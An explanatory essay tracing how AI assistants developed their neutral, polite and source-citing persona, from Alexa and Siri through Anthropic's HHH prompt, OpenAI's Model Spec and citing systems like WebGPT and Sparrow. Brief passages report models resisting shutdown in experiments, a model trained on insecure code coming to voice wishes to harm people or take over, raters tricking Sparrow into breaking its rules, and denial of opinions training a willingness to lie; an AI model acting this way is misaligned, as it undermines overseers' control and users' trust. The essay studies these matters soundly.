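Microsoft ran Cortana and XiaoIce at the same time and gave them very different personas for different purposes. When one XiaoIce user wrote that he had never had such a feeling before, XiaoIce answered, "Then, such a feeling starts now." Cortana's writers scripted a firm "no" to any flirtation. In Microsoft's *Building personalities for AI*, Jonathan Foster, who led those writers, explains that flirtation did not fit the product's purpose and could invite bad behaviour. He also rejects the Turing Test as a goal, and his colleague Deborah Harrison says that users should never be in doubt about whether they are talking to a machine. Purpose may not explain the whole difference between the personas, since Microsoft designed XiaoIce for China first and varied its persona by region.

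Amazon's writers have said the most about politics. In Refinery29's *Writing For Alexa Becomes More Complicated In The #MeToo Era* (2017), Farah Houston of the personality team says that most Alexa users wanted to know whom it would vote for during the 2016 presidential election. The writers considered having Alexa pick a real candidate, pick a joke candidate, or explain that an AI has no right to vote. They decided it would say that there were no voting booths in the cloud, but that it would vote for BB-8, a robot from *Star Wars*, because it "likes the way he rolls". Houston says one of the team's main principles is "Alexa doesn't upset her customers".

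Alexa did have some opinions. It backed the Philadelphia Eagles to win the 2018 Super Bowl (Huddleston, 2018, *Amazon’s Alexa Is Rooting for the Eagles Over the Patriots*). It also called itself a feminist, like "anyone who believes in bridging the inequality between men and women". But Heather Zorn, who directed the Alexa engagement team, told Refinery29 that Amazon limited such statements because people "of different political persuasions and views" would have the device at home. Before the 2020 election, Amazon's *Alexa, tell me about the election* stated that Alexa had no opinions on politics or candidates, and promised objective election information from hundreds of sources, such as a candidate's position on education.

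Apple was more cautious about feminism. Its internal guidelines from June 2018, which a former contractor leaked to The Guardian, advised that "In nearly all cases, Siri doesn't have a point of view." Engadget's *Apple rewrote Siri to dodge questions about feminism and #MeToo* (2019) reports that Siri could favour equality but not call itself a feminist. The Next Web's *Apple wants Siri to stay neutral on feminism* (2019) lists the developers' three options for sensitive topics as "don't engage", "deflect" and "inform". The Mac Observer's *Siri Script Rewritten to Deflect Feminism Questions* reports that even a deflection had to be neutral. It also quotes Apple's defence that Siri should be relevant to all customers and "factual with inclusive responses rather than offer opinions".

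### Deflection without argument

By 2018, Apple and Amazon were already avoiding political opinions in their mass-market products. Alexa was doing so more than four years before ChatGPT was released. Both companies gave much the same reason, that their customers disagreed. This is good evidence that a broad customer base can push a company towards neutrality. It does not explain why an assistant would present balanced arguments, because a joke about BB-8 was enough to keep customers happy.

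Earlier voice assistants also had the polite manner of current chatbots. Amazon's *The Alexa Personality*, a guide for outside developers, describes Alexa as cooperative, attentive and patient, and not pompous or preachy. Their humour has lasted less well. Apple's guidelines called Siri "playful", but current models differ widely on that trait in Krishna and colleagues' rankings.

Deflection may have been the best these assistants could do. Few people want to hear a long spoken answer, and the writers mostly prepared replies to questions that users kept asking. Alexa still relied on hand-made overrides in September 2024, when it gave reasons to vote for Kamala Harris but declined to give any for Donald Trump. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* reports that Alexa had generated the Harris answer before Amazon added an override. Over 43 days, users had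 asked for reasons to vote for Trump about 14,000 times and for Harris only 225 times, so Amazon may have dealt with the more common question first.

Meena and BlenderBot could produce new sentences on any subject, but their developers had not equipped them to make long or well-sourced arguments. Both teams removed training messages that were longer than 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) or contained a web address. The training data therefore had few examples of people arguing at length or linking to a source, and neither model could write more than 128 tokens at a time.

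Apple now appears to expect much more from its assistant than neutral deflection. Cassinelli's *Read The Siri AI System Prompt For Yourself* quotes the newer Siri AI's leaked system prompt, which calls for "sourced citations grounding every claim".

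## How the assistant character was written down

The writers behind Cortana and Alexa scripted their characters one answer at a time. Large language models made most of that work unnecessary, because anyone could describe a character in a few sentences and have the model write its lines. Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game released in December 2019, were among the first to do this. A player typed an action, and a language model (at first OpenAI's GPT-2, later GPT-3) wrote what happened next. Some players skipped the adventure and described a conversation with a friendly, helpful AI instead, so they could ask it questions.

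The model had no training as an assistant. It was continuing a story that included one, and the character lasted only until the story ended. But the players had found the method that companies would later use.

### A prompt written for an experiment

Anthropic's researchers used the same method in 2021 to study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human preferences and values. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) argues that researchers once had a good excuse for not tackling this problem directly, because they had no capable general-purpose AI to test, but that language models had changed this. The team wanted an assistant that people could ask about anything, and the simplest way to get one was to put a long prompt in front of a base model. The prompt contained 14 fictional conversations between a person and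 an AI assistant, totaling about 4,600 words. Two of the researchers wrote it "in an ad hoc manner" before the team had built any tests.

jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, a public file on the code-sharing site GitHub, opens by describing the assistant as "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". The assistant gives caveats when it is unsure, but "doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful". In the file's conversations, it proposes a taste test to settle whether pasta water needs salt, writes Python code, and talks a user through annoyance at a friend's unruly child. When a user doubts the advice to go to an emergency room, its reply begins, "Gosh! I can see why this is a tricky issue." When asked for a poem sceptical about marriage, the assistant recites one by Yeats, gets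 the title wrong ("The Collarbone of a Hair") and then admits it may have misremembered.

In one political conversation, a user asks about Bangladesh's election of June 1996. The assistant first recommends Google or Wikipedia because its memory is hazy. The user has no internet access, so the assistant gives the result as a series of tentative questions and asks the user to check them. In another, a parent is angry that their daughter called Thomas Jefferson terrible, and asks whether he really had many slaves and treated them badly. The assistant replies, "That is true." It softens this by adding that normal behaviour was very different in Jefferson's day, but it doesn't take the parent's side.

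This character is recognisably an ancestor of today's chatbots. Like them, it is polite, hedges, and corrects a user who would prefer another answer. But it is chattier, asks many more questions, and sends the user elsewhere for evidence instead of citing any. The habit of citing evidence came from other projects, such as OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow. The opening description includes no instruction to balance the sides of a political argument.

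Askell and colleagues summed up the character as helpful, honest and harmless, and these criteria don't require balance either. They chose them because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely and asks for any details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information, admits the limits of its abilities and is right 80 per cent of the time when it claims to be 80 per cent confident. A harmless one avoids being offensive or discriminatory, refuses to help build a bomb and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. The researchers acknowledged that the criteria were partly subjective and could conflict, and they left responsibility for defining them to whoever deployed an AI.

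An assistant could meet all three criteria and still campaign for a higher minimum wage, as long as its facts were right and its tone was civil. It could also decline to discuss the subject for fear of causing offence. Even-handedness is therefore a choice about how to reconcile the three words, though perhaps the most natural one for a company with customers across the political spectrum.

### Making the prompt permanent

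The prompt took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens the model could read at once, and the model had to process it again for every conversation. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a model to behave as if the prompt were there, a technique they called context distillation.

Call the prompt C and any other piece of text X. The original model, with the prompt in front of it, assigns X a probability p₀(X|C). The researchers took a copy of the model, showed it no prompt, and adjusted its parameters θ until its own probabilities p_θ(X) came close to those of the prompted original. In symbols, they minimised

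L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match.

Training the model on the text of the prompt, the more obvious method, would have had a different effect from distillation. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has just read the list predicts 64 next, whereas training on the list teaches a model that such lists exist, without making it predict 64 at the start of a fresh page. Similarly, training on the 14 conversations would teach a model that conversations like these are common, while distillation makes it act as though it had just read them and had to write the fifteenth.

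Distillation worked well, but in blind comparisons contractors still preferred the model with the real prompt to the distilled one about 53 per cent of the time. They also seemed to like the assistant less when its prompt contained one conversation instead of 14, which suggests that the extra conversations did more than show the model the format.

More surprisingly, models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour, even though the prompt contained no example of the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. Askell and colleagues credited the "personality" that the prompt had given the models.

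### The argument of "the void"

In June 2025, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published "the void", an essay of about 17,000 words about such gaps. Its argument starts with the purpose of the 2021 paper. Anthropic's researchers were worried about AI systems more advanced than any that existed, so they had a base model play the part of one and studied how it behaved. They wrote the character quickly for this experiment and weren't designing a personality for hundreds of millions of people to talk to.

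The paper mostly supports this, both in its title and in its casual account of how the prompt came about. But Askell and colleagues were doing more than practising for the future. They also hoped that a helpful, honest and harmless model would reduce the harm that existing language models were already doing.

The essay then argues that the model's training data included plenty about politicians but nothing about this assistant, because no such assistant had existed. A few adjectives and some sample dialogue showed how the character talked, but little of what it believed, wanted or cared about. The model had to fill in the rest, and nostalgebraist's title refers to this empty space in the character.

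Finally, other developers copied the character before anyone had completed it. OpenAI's researchers adopted the three words from Askell and colleagues in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. ChatGPT made the character famous, and people posted its replies across the web, along with jokes, complaints and theories about it. Later models were trained on this text, so their training data now includes descriptions of what an AI assistant is like, many of them based on ChatGPT. On this view, the most noticeable traits of today's assistants come either from early human choices, some of them thoughtless, or from the models filling in what the humans left out.

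This explains the shared manner better than the politics. A character with no settled beliefs should give inconsistent opinions when forced to choose, yet GPT-6.1 Sol almost always picked the Democrat in Convovo's test. Its consistent leaning could have come from raters' preferences, the balance of opinion in the training text, or even the many articles that describe ChatGPT as left-leaning.

One reply to the essay was that Anthropic had already begun to fill the gap. In its Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against written principles, and by 2024 Anthropic was using a version of the method to give Claude a detailed character. Every round of this training pushes the model towards the same description, whereas human raters each have their own idea of a good answer. nostalgebraist agreed with the basic approach but wanted Anthropic to go further and drop the separate training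 for helpfulness and harmlessness, arguing that a model given a helpful character should be helpful without it.

Others doubted that a model ends up with the character written for it. An assistant will answer no when asked whether it would resist being shut down, but models have resisted shutdown in experiments. A fuller description of the character might not make what models do match what they say.

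The reply most relevant to neutrality was that developers had deliberately kept the description thin, because they felt entitled to rule out obviously bad behaviour but not to decide what a machine that everyone uses should believe. If so, the assistant's reticence about the minimum wage reflects modesty, or at least caution, more than oversight. OpenAI has since given a similar reason for not letting its models act on the company's own idea of the good.

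### Why the character persists

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues set out a more general account of the same process, called the persona selection model. In their account, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters that a base model can already imitate. They do not claim that the idea is original, and they cite nostalgebraist among the people who had it earlier.

Its main prediction is that training a model on one behavior can change others. Each training example pairs a request with a reply, and the model in effect learns what sort of character would give that reply. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security holes into a colleague's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made the whole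 character more malicious. The effect disappeared when the requests openly asked for insecure code, because the model was then just doing what the user asked.

If traits come in bundles like this, a company that rewards only careful, balanced answers may also get the calm tone and tidy structure, since people who write such answers tend to write that way. That would help explain why the traits of the neutral persona usually appear together even though they can exist separately.

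Marks and colleagues also report evidence that the Assistant draws on what models learned before they were trained as assistants. The pattern of internal activity that separates the ordinary assistant from fools and pirates, which Lu and colleagues found in finished chatbots, is already present in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Other researchers found that internal features for chatbots such as Alexa and for video game characters are active during chats with an AI assistant. A model's training data in 2021 had no examples of the assistant that Anthropic wanted, but it did include text about Alexa, consultants, librarians and HAL 9000.

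Since then, each generation's training text has also included the previous generation's output. Marks and colleagues expect that if a developer left its model's emotional expressions alone during post-training, the model would mostly imitate the expressions common in its training text, "especially of previous generation AI assistants". The same should hold for any trait that a developer neglects. Some Chinese developers deliberately trained their models on a rival's answers, but even without doing so, a new company with no view on how its chatbot should talk will tend to get one that talks like ChatGPT.

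This kind of inheritance can preserve a character but can't have started it. The web had hardly any assistant transcripts before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the forums and newspapers that made up much of the training text are full of people taking sides. The persona selection model is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues discuss mistakes that no human character would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and attribute them to the model's lack of skill at playing the Assistant. That may well be true, but an explanation that can account for such exceptions so easily needs other support. They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour their explanation covers.

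### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI published its first full description of the character in May 2024, in the *Model Spec* (2024), which was meant for its own staff as well as the public. Researchers and data labellers were to use it as guidelines for creating RLHF material. OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, but had based parts of it on documents already in use for RLHF. Some of the rules are therefore older than the Model Spec. The default of assuming an objective point of view may be one of them, so the late publication date is weaker evidence that the Model Spec had no influence.

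The 2024 edition told the model to be objective on contested questions and not to try to change anyone's mind. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* noted that such principles read much like those of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, and that OpenAI planned to explore whether models could learn from the document directly. A critic quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* called the approach well-intentioned but crude. The critic argued that institutions often present both sides to avoid looking biased, and that a model would do better to separate factual claims from value judgments and point out where people's values conflict.

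OpenAI expanded the rule in February 2025 under the heading "Seek the truth together". The model should behave like "a high-integrity human assistant", which meant that it should not steer users with an agenda, should default to objectivity and should be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. The same edition committed the company to intellectual freedom, with no idea inherently off limits for discussion. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called OpenAI naive or disingenuous for implying that a model could give "important context" without becoming part of the controversy.

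In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) ranked every instruction by authority. Root rules, which nobody could override, came first, followed by system-level instructions, which only OpenAI could set, then developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines. Even a hint can override a guideline. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style are guidelines, but that objectivity ranks one level higher, with truthfulness, and only an explicit instruction can override it. A user who writes like a union organiser may therefore get a friendly answer about the minimum wage, but would have to ask explicitly for a partisan one.

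The sample answers in the October 2025 edition show where OpenAI drew the lines:

- Asked whether it prefers the current or the former president, the model says that it has no personal political beliefs and offers to discuss both men's policies. Telling the user "I like whichever president you like!" is a violation.
- A user who insists that it must pick a side gets the result of an imaginary coin toss. The model should also remind users who press it that its answer need not reflect its developer's view.
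- "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" is a request for persuasion, and the model should supply it. Replying that it isn't there to convince anyone, which sounds like obedience to the 2024 rule, now breaks the rules.
- Asked about Tiananmen Square, it should describe the massacre and the censorship that followed. A refusal fails, and so does a bland paragraph on the square's cultural heritage.
- Asked whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, it should say "Absolutely!" An answer that dwells on the nation's failings fails as "heavy-handed".

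Some Americans would dispute the judgment in the last example, which treats patriotic celebration as uncontroversial and criticism of it as an agenda. OpenAI presumably saw a user who needed reassurance, and most people would agree. But the example shows that a rule of objectivity depends on many small decisions about what is controversial.

Developers could override the default without telling their users. In another example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model tells a user that it does not believe in the policy. OpenAI conceded that the user may not know about the instruction. It set a stricter rule for itself than for developers, promising never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other consumer products.

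OpenAI gave several reasons for this. In its work on political bias, it said that ChatGPT is useful for learning only if people trust it to be objective. In March 2026 it added that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The rulebook also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal. These reasons could all be true, and it's impossible to tell from a published rulebook which mattered most.

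The Model Spec doesn't show how much its rules changed OpenAI's models. OpenAI calls the rules descriptive in many ways, and usually writes them to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models already do. A sentence in the Model Spec may therefore have caused a behaviour or recorded one that the model already had.

The Model Spec edition of 29 October 2026 keeps both the rule on contested questions and the explicit override. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should not assume that people want a particular perspective just because it thinks they would like to hear it. This wording rules out an easy form of sycophancy. It matters more now because, under the same edition, the model should make greater use of past conversations and memories, which often reveal a user's politics.

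OpenAI dropped style rules and instead lets style adapt to what people prefer. Mowshowitz objects that the cuts went beyond style. OpenAI used whole sections of earlier editions to tell the model to love humanity and be curious, but reduced both to traces. He would have given both more weight, and he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style.

The document also now refers to "GPT". A year earlier, OpenAI had used "model" and "assistant" as near synonyms, explaining that the assistant was the only participant in a conversation that the model was meant to play. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. An assistant in the sense of 1966 or 2021 mostly waits for the next message. The document still limits GPT's judgment, however. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes,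 GPT may point out what a user could come to regret, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has made.

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish rulebooks of this kind, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Constantin notes that Microsoft published one in September 2026.

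### Anthropic's character

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the latest edition widened the difference. Anthropic's approach dates from Claude 3, its first model with character training, released in March 2024. Staff wrote traits for Claude, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude then generated messages relevant to a trait, wrote several replies to each and ranked the replies by how well they fitted its character. Anthropic used the rankings to train the model further, without human raters, although people checked how each trait changed its behaviour.

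When Anthropic explained the method that June, it considered three obvious ways for a model to handle politics and found fault with each. Adopting the views of whoever it was talking to would be pandering, and holding moderate views would still mean holding political views. Anthropic also rejected having the model claim to have no opinions, because models pick up biases and opinions in training, some of them unintended. A model that denies having them will seem more objective than it is.

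Amanda Askell, the lead author of the 2021 paper, leads the work on Claude's character and shares this view that models are not neutral. In 2024 Anthropic settled instead on a model that looks at a question from many perspectives, is open about its leanings, and is willing to disagree with views it considers unethical, extreme or factually mistaken. This character was more opinionated than the one in OpenAI's document of the previous month. On the minimum wage, it would still have set out both sides, but it was freer to add that it leaned one way.

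Anthropic has since become more reserved. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 explains at length, mostly in prose, what character Claude should have and why. It says Claude should be as reticent on political questions as a professional who serves the whole public, such as a judge or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral rather than loaded terms, make the best case for a position when asked, and not volunteer its own opinions on the most divisive issues. This reticence applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even to people who won't like it.

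Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as an attempt to create a new archetype for Claude to take after, in place of the AIs in films. Anthropic trains its models on text of this sort and also judges their answers by it. In 2025, nostalgebraist complained that people had imagined harmful AIs in far more detail than good ones, and the constitution comes close to providing the missing detail.

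OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for almost the same answer on the minimum wage, but they still differ on what the model should say about itself. In OpenAI's samples from 2025, the model denies holding any opinion, whereas the constitution allows Claude to acknowledge that it has a view and decline to share it. A user may barely notice, since both models go on to the arguments. But the persona selection model implies that the difference could matter in training. Marks and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has to keep its system prompt secret. Training it to claim that it doesn't know the contents makes the character more willing to lie, and training it to answer that it can't reveal them avoids this. A model that denies having political preferences but shows them when forced to choose may also be becoming more willing to lie.

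The two approaches have made much less difference to how the models sound. One company wrote ranked rules and the other described a character, yet the GPT and Claude models had the most similar trait preferences of any pair that Krishna and colleagues compared. Such different documents are unlikely to be the main reason for the similarity. The common ancestor of 2021 and whatever pressures acted on both companies at once are more likely explanations.

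## Why assistants came to cite sources

Anthropic's assistant of 2021 did not cite sources. Researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind taught models to cite them largely because of a practical problem with RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Raters can reward true answers only if they can tell which answers are true. A rater comparing two fluent paragraphs on an unfamiliar subject may pick the more confident one, and the model then learns to sound confident. Fact-checking every claim from scratch would be slow and often beyond the rater's knowledge, so the researchers trained the models to supply evidence.

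### A browser for GPT-3

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". At each step, the model read a summary that included the question and part of the current page, then issued one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, finding a phrase, scrolling, or quoting a passage. The browser saved each quotation with the page's title and domain. When the model stopped browsing, it used the saved quotations to write an answer. Another command ended the search without an answer if the question was nonsensical or controversial, so WebGPT could skip a divisive question instead of setting out both sides.

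GPT-3 could not yet use the browser's commands, so contractors first used the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and the model was trained to imitate them. They then compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each answer's sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and finally chose the more useful answer. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues did not require contractors to do independent research, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. Even so, a comparison took about ten minutes, and two contractors agreed only 73 per cent of the time.

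The researchers used the final choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting what raters would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Contractors preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56 per cent of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. For the Reddit comparison, OpenAI removed the citations and hired new contractors, so that result doesn't depend on citations looking impressive. It may partly reflect style, since WebGPT still wrote differently from Reddit users.

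### Groundedness, quotations and rules

A month later, Google described LaMDA, a chatbot trained on nearly 40 times as many words as Meena. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure called groundedness. It is the percentage of replies containing claims about the outside world in which authoritative sources can support those claims. The chatbot first drafted a reply, then sent queries to a search system and revised the draft. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Miró, whose active years ended before her first solo exhibitions. The chatbot found no support for this. Its revised reply instead mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and included a link.

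The revised reply began, "Oh wow, her life course is so inspiring", which shows that a chatbot can cite a source and still gush. It could also still invent a life for itself. "I baked three cakes last week" needed no source because it was part of an improvised persona, but a claim about when Julius Caesar was born needed one. LaMDA scored 73.2 per cent for groundedness and gave a link in 65 per cent of the replies that needed one. Thoppilan and colleagues called the second figure "citation accuracy", although it doesn't measure whether the linked page supported the reply.

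A reader given only a link has to find the relevant passage. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind system that displayed the passage itself. GopherCite passed the user's question to Google Search, read the results, and wrote an answer followed by a page title and a quotation. As the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only text that matched the page word for word, so the model could not make one up.

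Raters then judged whether the answer was a reasonable reply to the question ("plausible") and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true ("supported"). The best versions passed both tests on 80 per cent of short factual questions and 67 per cent of questions needing an explanation. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions.

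An answer could still be false even when its source supported it. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer plausible and supported. Menick and colleagues point out that the true answer is harder to support, because a system that has to quote needs a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

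DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, could cite evidence during a conversation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how it wrote eight candidate replies, four using search results and four without. One reward model predicted which reply raters would prefer, and another predicted whether a reply broke any of 23 rules. Sparrow sent the reply with the best combined score. If that reply used search results, a panel beside it showed the retrieved passage.

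The researchers wrote separate rules because raters agreed more often on specific harms than on whether a reply was harmful in general. They gave each rater one rule and asked them to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and the raters succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. One rule was "Do not claim to have preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs." Two months before ChatGPT appeared, Sparrow was already citing evidence and declining to claim opinions, much as many assistants do now.

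On factual questions, raters found Sparrow's replies with evidence plausible and supported 78 per cent of the time. They also called Sparrow trustworthy after 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 54 per cent for a model without search. That model also lacked Sparrow's other training, so the evidence panel may not explain the whole difference. Glaese and colleagues did not study whether the sources were trustworthy. They had not blocked internet forums, and Sparrow often found convincing support there and elsewhere for medical advice and even for stereotypes.

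### From the laboratory to search engines

Search engines were the first commercial products to cite in this way. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) examined Microsoft's Bing Chat, Perplexity, NeevaAI and YouChat, which they describe as patterned after work such as the four research systems. Each product gave a language model the user's question along with search results and displayed numbered links in the answer. Microsoft reported 45 million chats in the first month of Bing Chat's public preview.

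In March 2023, neither ChatGPT nor Google's Bard had links to sources. OpenAI had published WebGPT almost a year before it released ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT became famous without a browser. OpenAI launched search with linked sources in ChatGPT in October 2024. Chatbots therefore did not need citations to win users, and citations became part of the neutral persona later than politeness did. Bing Chat was already citing sources when its "Sydney" persona alarmed journalists, so citations did not make a chatbot restrained either.

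Search companies had their own reasons to show links. Their users already expected links, and a model that reads search results can answer questions about events after its training. The companies also depend on publishers, who have long let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors. An answer without links would use the publishers' work without sending them visitors.

Publishers wanted assistants to send them visitors and credit their work. In December 2023 OpenAI signed an agreement with the German publisher Axel Springer under which ChatGPT would name and link to the publisher's articles when summarizing them. Barbara Massing, who heads the German broadcaster DW, argues in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that publishers can't produce high-quality journalism without proper attribution. In Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public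 service media* (2026), Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) complains that AI companies hide bylines and editorial principles from audiences.

Links have probably brought less traffic than publishers hoped. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. This low rate also weakens the original case for citations, because OpenAI's contractors had the quotations in front of them and were paid to judge them. Reeves argues in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026) that publishers play a crucial part in making AI answers plausible. If so, an AI company benefits from displaying a well-known name even when nobody follows the link.

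### How well citations support the text

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of the four search engines in early 2023. Human annotators checked what share of the sentences were fully supported by their citations and what share of the citations supported the sentences they accompanied. They also rated how useful each answer seemed.

| Search engine | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence | Apparent usefulness (out of 5) |
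|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, only 51.5 per cent of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5 per cent of citations were accurate. Engines with more accurate citations tended to seem less useful. The correlation was −0.96, but it rests on only four engines. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying from the cited pages explains it. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use.

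More recent audits, using different methods, still find many faults. In *DeepTRACE* (2025), Salesforce researchers split answers into individual statements and compared each with the sources listed for it. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across systems including ChatGPT's models, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini.

The EBU and the BBC ran one of the largest audits, published as the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers,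 mainly because of poor sourcing.

Broadcasters have an interest in showing that chatbots misuse their work, and journalists may apply stricter standards than ordinary readers. The BBC found even more errors in a study earlier in 2025, and all four companies have since released newer models. But the EBU's campaign was still using the October 2025 figures in July 2026, and Forum AI still found many factual errors in its May 2026 tests.

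Longer searches don't necessarily make citations more accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested "deep research" agents, which can draw on hundreds of web pages to write a report, on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant, and whether the facts matched those pages. As the agents searched more, factual accuracy consistently fell, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed stable. A reader who only glanced at the links would therefore not notice the decline.

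### How the choice of sources carries a slant

Most of these measures test only whether a page supports the sentence that cites it, so a well-footnoted polemic on the minimum wage could pass. It may look neutral, because somebody else appears to be making each claim and readers can't see the studies the model left out.

The researchers who taught models to cite had anticipated this. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations made WebGPT look more authoritative, and that their training rewarded it for picking references that raters would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly reflect the evidence. WebGPT also usually accepted the assumptions in a question, so a user who asked why minimum wages destroy jobs might have received good sources supporting that claim. Menick and colleagues also worried about quotations that present one view as fact where society has no consensus.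 Both teams suggested having models search for evidence against a claim as well as for it.

Salesforce's audit suggests the worry was justified. On debate questions, the search engines and research agents it covered often gave one-sided and very confident answers, even though they cited sources. The "deep research" modes were less overconfident but still highly one-sided.

The choice of news outlets can also favour one political side. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) examined the political leaning and quality of the outlets that AI search systems cited. Right-leaning outlets received 1.2 per cent of news citations from Perplexity's models, 0.8 per cent from Google's and 0.3 per cent from OpenAI's. About nine in ten or more of the sources were high quality. A company that prefers outlets rated as reliable could therefore end up with few conservative ones. Whether that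 is a bias depends partly on whether the ratings are fair.

Citations do not always lean left. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 web-search answers from a system in Iceland and matched 153 references to outlets in a national survey. Of these, 57 per cent were to outlets with right-leaning audiences. An outlet's audience is only a rough guide to its content, but the result suggests the slant depends on what a search returns in each country. Convovo's midterm test also found that GPT and Grok relied on very different sites.

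The Icelandic system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The cause could be technical rather than political, such as how the search tool indexes RÚV's site. A user reading a single answer with working links to other Icelandic outlets would have had no reason to notice the omission.

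## What training on human ratings contributes

Raters can check a factual claim against its source, but no source settles whether the minimum wage should rise, so on such questions they can only pick the answer they prefer. If training on these choices makes a model even-handed, the reason could be the raters' preferences, the way the training combines them, or the company's instructions to raters about what to reward.

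### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking shows which answer in every pair the contractor preferred, so ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons.

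These pairs train the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater will choose answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ),

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being the rater's choice. A lead of one point raises the better answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale. The researchers adjust the reward model until the choices that the contractors really made are as probable as possible.

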